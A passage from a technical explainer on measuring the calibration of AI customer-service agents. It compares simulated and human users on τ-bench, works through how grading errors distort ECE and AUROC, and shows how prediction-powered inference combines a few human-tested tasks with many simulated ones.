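The agent also can't easily estimate how unpredictable its user is. Oh and colleagues describe the uncertainty of a run as the sum of the uncertainty in the first request, in each of the agent's actions and in each reply from the user or a tool. On τ²-bench, they calculated how improbable the user's messages were, on average, according to both the simulator that wrote them and the agent's own model. The two sets of values differed markedly, so a score that uses the agent's model to judge the user's messages would misjudge this part of the uncertainty. This comparison is possible only in simulation, because with human users there is no true probability to compare against. Oh and colleagues suggest using a separate model to predict the replies, which showed some promise in their tests.

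The agent's measured success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the customer model. Success rates, averaged over three passes, were 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the agent's confidence stayed the same, its signed gap would differ by almost nine points between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5. The researchers couldn't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 played the customer better or had seen the benchmark's tasks during training.

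### The same agent with people and with simulators

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following the instructions. The highest success rate with any of the 31 models was 77.8%, about 14 points above the rate with people, so a typical simulator overstates success by less than that.

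Simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The person typed only those and couldn't identify the order when asked, and the conversation took eight turns. The simulated customer answered in full sentences, the agent found the order immediately, and the conversation took three turns. Simulated conversations aren't always shorter, though. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, they averaged 16.2 turns, compared with about 15 for conversations with people in the United States.

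In that second study, participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tested GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks. The success rate was 45.2% with the American participants and 50.0% with simulated users. The simulated rate is 50.0% because the researchers ran the benchmark five times and picked three tasks from each of six success levels, from 0% to 100%, which average 50%. When they later reran the 18 tasks with altered simulator prompts, the success rates were between 46.7% and 55.6%, so 50% is plausible. But with 90 simulated runs, the simulated rate has a standard error of about four points, and the overall 4.8-point difference is not significant.

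The differences between groups of people are clearer. Success was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among speakers over 55, it was about 19 points. Testing with a single simulated customer hides such differences, so an agent that is calibrated on average could still be badly overconfident with one group.

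Both studies also report an "expected calibration error", which sorts tasks by difficulty and averages the absolute difference between the success rates with people and with simulators. It does not involve the agent's confidence. Seshadri and colleagues found 0.151 for the American participants. Part of this would appear even if simulators behaved exactly like people, because an agent that failed a task five times out of five has often had some bad luck and will tend to do better on the next attempt. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their own version of the measure to compare groups of human participants with each other, and found 0.081. The simulator closest to people had 0.096, so by this measure it is hardly distinguishable from another group of people. The worst simulator in their main table had 0.220.

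So the evidence on stated confidence is indirect. If the success rate changes with the customer but the agent's confidence doesn't, the signed gap changes by the same amount as the success rate. An airline can measure this directly by recording the agent's confidence in both kinds of conversation.

### Can an evaluator tell a good simulator from a bad one?

A more capable model does not necessarily simulate a customer better, and prompting does not reliably make it more realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, ask questions and show frustration. On 50 tasks, it became less polite and revealed less at the start, as they intended. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people, and its score on their overall measure of similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

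Measures of simulator quality can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, such as making it pursue the wrong goal, stop too early, or favour one agent. Three published sets of quality measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults. All three missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. The sets' combined scores also rated simulators that approved broken work above the unmodified ones. This matters most where the simulated user's approval serves as the label, because every wrongly approved run then counts as a success.

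The researchers' measures detected all ten faults, which is less impressive than it sounds because they designed both the faults and the measures. When they compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that best reproduced the ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like real users. As with the learned simulators of environments, a correct ranking doesn't guarantee a correct success rate.

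### What a 7% grading error does to calibration

An automated grader can be a program that compares databases or a language model that reads the record of the run. Suppose it mislabels 7% of successes and 7% of failures, at random. If a group of runs truly succeeds with probability p, its apparent success rate is

apparent rate = 0.93p + 0.07(1 − p)

For p = 0.9 the apparent rate is 0.844, so an agent that correctly states 90% on these runs appears overconfident by almost six points. At p = 0.1 the apparent rate is 0.156, so the agent appears underconfident, and at p = 0.5 the errors cancel. For a calibrated agent with scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, these errors add about 0.03 to the ECE. Unlike binning bias, this increase doesn't shrink with more runs.

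Grading errors distort the AUROC most when failures are rare. Among 1,000 runs of an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the grader correctly marks about 47 failures and marks about 67 successes as failures. More than half of the apparent failures are successes, so a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to be 0.62. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the same AUROC would appear to be 0.75. A conformal threshold set from these apparent failures is usually too strict, because the mislabelled successes tend to have high scores. The airline would let through fewer failures than its limit permits, but staff would check more good runs.

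If the error rate e is known and the same for successes and failures, the airline can reverse the calculation:

true rate = (apparent rate − e) / (1 − 2e)

Correcting an apparent 0.844 with e = 0.07 gives 0.90 again, but correcting it with a wrong estimate of e = 0.03 gives 0.87. Estimating e requires trusted labels, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a language model to check whether participants had played their roles and answered the survey properly, and one researcher judged 51 of the same conversations by hand. The model and the researcher disagreed on eight (16%), and the 95% interval for that rate is about 8% to 28%.

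Errors are also rarely random. In the same study, GPT-5.1 gave the agent much better ratings than people did for seeming human, but slightly worse ones for completing the task. A grader may also be misled by an agent's confident closing message, and its errors would then be most frequent where the agent's confidence is highest, which the formula can't correct for.

Even a mechanical label can differ from the customer's judgment. Participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Given the 63.6% success rate, the label and the participant's judgment differed in about 47% of conversations. Either can be wrong, because customers can't see whether the database is correct and some of τ-bench's answer keys are wrong. A customer may also report failure when the agent rightly refused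 a request that the policy forbids. Before choosing a label, the airline therefore has to decide whether its confidence score should predict a correct booking or a satisfied customer.

### Labels from hindsight

A language model can also label the steps of a run after it has ended, when the consequences are visible. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, use such labels to improve the confidence of a critic, a model that estimates before each action whether it will help. Their method has four steps:

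1. The critic gives each proposed action a confidence score before the agent carries it out.
2. After the run, a language model reads the whole record, including what happened after each action, and votes five times on whether the action was productive.
3. The majority vote becomes the label, which a memory bank stores with the situation, the action and the critic's original score.
4. When a similar situation comes up, the critic sees the two most similar productive actions and the two most similar unproductive ones.

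The tests covered 1,009 web tasks, 1,000 phone tasks and 200 command-line tasks, with three models. The method had the lowest ECE and Brier score and the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task set. In the paper's highlighted examples, its ECE was 14% to 54% lower than that of the best alternative that needs no training. The hindsight labels achieved up to 95% of the ECE improvement that came from filling the bank with the benchmarks' own labels.

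This is good evidence for using hindsight labels to improve a score. The researchers still used the benchmarks' labels to measure the result, so it isn't evidence that a study can do without trusted labels. The practical gain in ranking was modest. In the web tasks, about 20% of the actions were correct, and discarding the half with the lowest confidence raised this to about 29%.

Voting removes only errors that vary from vote to vote. If each vote were wrong 15% of the time independently, the majority of five would be wrong less than 3% of the time. If the model instead misreads the same records in the same way every time, the majority is still wrong 15% of the time. Zeng and colleagues always used the same model as critic and labeller. They name this as a limitation, because a shared error could make the critic's scores and the labels agree when both are wrong.

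### Correcting many cheap results with a few trusted ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the cheap results without trusting them. The airline tests n tasks with both people and simulated users, and another N tasks with simulated users only. The difference between the two on the shared tasks corrects the simulated result. With a tunable weight λ, the estimate is

estimate = H + λ × (S_other − S_shared)

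H is the agent's success rate with people on the n shared tasks, S_shared is its success rate with simulated users on the same tasks, and S_other is its success rate with simulated users on the N others. Suppose the agent succeeds on 32 of 50 tasks (64%) with people, and on 76% of those tasks and 78% of the other 1,000 with simulated users. With λ = 1, which gives the original method from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the estimate is 0.64 + 0.78 − 0.76 = 66%. This is a little above 64% because the 50 shared tasks seem slightly harder than the others, but it is still far below the 78% from simulated users.

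If the shared tasks are a random sample from the same pool as the others, S_other and S_shared are equal on average, however wrong the simulator is. The term in brackets then averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. This no longer holds if the airline gives people only the easy tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend testing people on a smaller set that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks. The weighted sampling by difficulty group described earlier can provide that coverage and keep the estimate unbiased.

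Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance:

variance = σ_H²/n + λ²σ_S²(1/N + 1/n) − 2λ × Cov/n

Here σ_H² and σ_S² are the variances of single outcomes with people and with simulated users, and Cov is the covariance of the two outcomes on the same task. The best weight is

λ = Cov / ((1 + n/N) × σ_S²)

and it reduces the variance to

(σ_H²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N))

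where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If N is much larger than n, the number of human-tested tasks needed falls by about ρ². A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of them.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 70% of tasks with either human or simulated users, and the two outcomes differ on 15% of tasks, equally often in each direction. With 50 human-tested tasks, 1,000 simulated ones and λ = 1, the variance is 0.15/50 + 0.21/1,000, or 0.0032. The 50 human-tested tasks alone would give 0.21/50, or 0.0042. The combined data are therefore as precise as about 65 human-tested tasks (0.21/0.0032). The best weight, λ = 0.61, raises this to 82. The next table shows the equivalent number of human-tested tasks for the same sample sizes at other rates of disagreement.

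| Tasks on which the outcomes differ | Worth with λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 174 | 192 |
| 10% | 95 | 112 |
| 15% | 65 | 82 |
| 20% | 50 | 68 |
| 30% | 34 | 54 |
| 42% | 24 | 50 |

With λ = 1, the gain disappears at 20% disagreement, and beyond that the airline would do better to ignore the simulated runs. *No Free Lunch* (2025) explains that the variance at λ = 1 depends on the difference between trusted and cheap labels, which can vary more than the trusted labels do. With the best λ, the gain disappears only at 42%, where the two outcomes are unrelated. The airline has to estimate λ from the same 50 tasks, which adds some error. By the usual formula for this kind of adjustment, the simulated results help only if their correlation with the human results is above about 0.14 for 50 shared tasks, or 0.35 for ten.

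Fifteen percent disagreement is optimistic for simulated users, because an agent's outcomes vary even when nothing about the customer changes. In the earlier example, where differences between tasks made up 48% of the variance, two runs of the same task disagreed about 22% of the time. Even a simulator that behaved exactly like people would disagree with a human run that often. The 50 tasks would be worth only 46 with λ = 1, and 64 with the best λ. Running each simulated task four times and averaging the results would raise the 64 to about 78, because the average is a more reliable measure of the task's difficulty. Repeats are therefore useful here if simulated runs are cheap.

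Graders don't have this problem, because a person and a model can judge the same run. With the symmetric 7% error from above and an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, the correlation between the two labels is 0.84. At that correlation, 50 runs labelled by both plus 1,000 labelled only by the grader give about as much precision as 150 runs labelled by people. Combining the labels this way also corrects the grader's bias without assuming that its errors are random, so at $10 per human label it is usually a better use of money than relying on the grader alone.

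Simulation also helps less when a benchmark has few tasks beyond those tested with people, and it adds nothing if people test every task. τ-bench has 165 tasks, so testing 50 with people leaves 115 for simulation only. At 15% disagreement, those 50 tasks then give about as much information as 70 tested with people, instead of the 82 possible on a much larger benchmark.

### Why the Brier score is easier to correct than the ECE

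The method works for any measure that is an average over runs. For the Brier score, the airline replaces each outcome in the formulas with the squared difference between confidence and label, once for the human conversation and once for the simulated one. For the signed gap, it uses confidence minus label. The airline has to recalculate ρ for each measure, and ρ may be lower than for the success rate if the agent's confidence already reflects how hard each task is.

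A grading error changes the Brier score more when the agent's confidence is close to 0 or 1. Mislabeling a run changes its squared error by 0.90 if the confidence is 0.95, but not at all if the confidence is 0.50. The airline can therefore have people check a larger share of the runs with extreme confidence, as long as it weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

The ECE is harder to correct because it takes an absolute value in each bin. The airline could correct the success rate in each bin separately, but 50 human-tested tasks in ten bins leave five per bin, too few to estimate a weight for each. The corrected rates would still be noisy, and taking absolute values would turn that noise into an upward bias. Suppose the simulated runs make the 50 tasks as informative as 82, with the same proportional gain in every bin. A perfectly calibrated agent would then have an average ECE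 of about 0.13, compared with 0.16 from the 50 tasks alone. The same data would reduce the standard error of its success rate from 6.5 to 5.0 points without adding bias.
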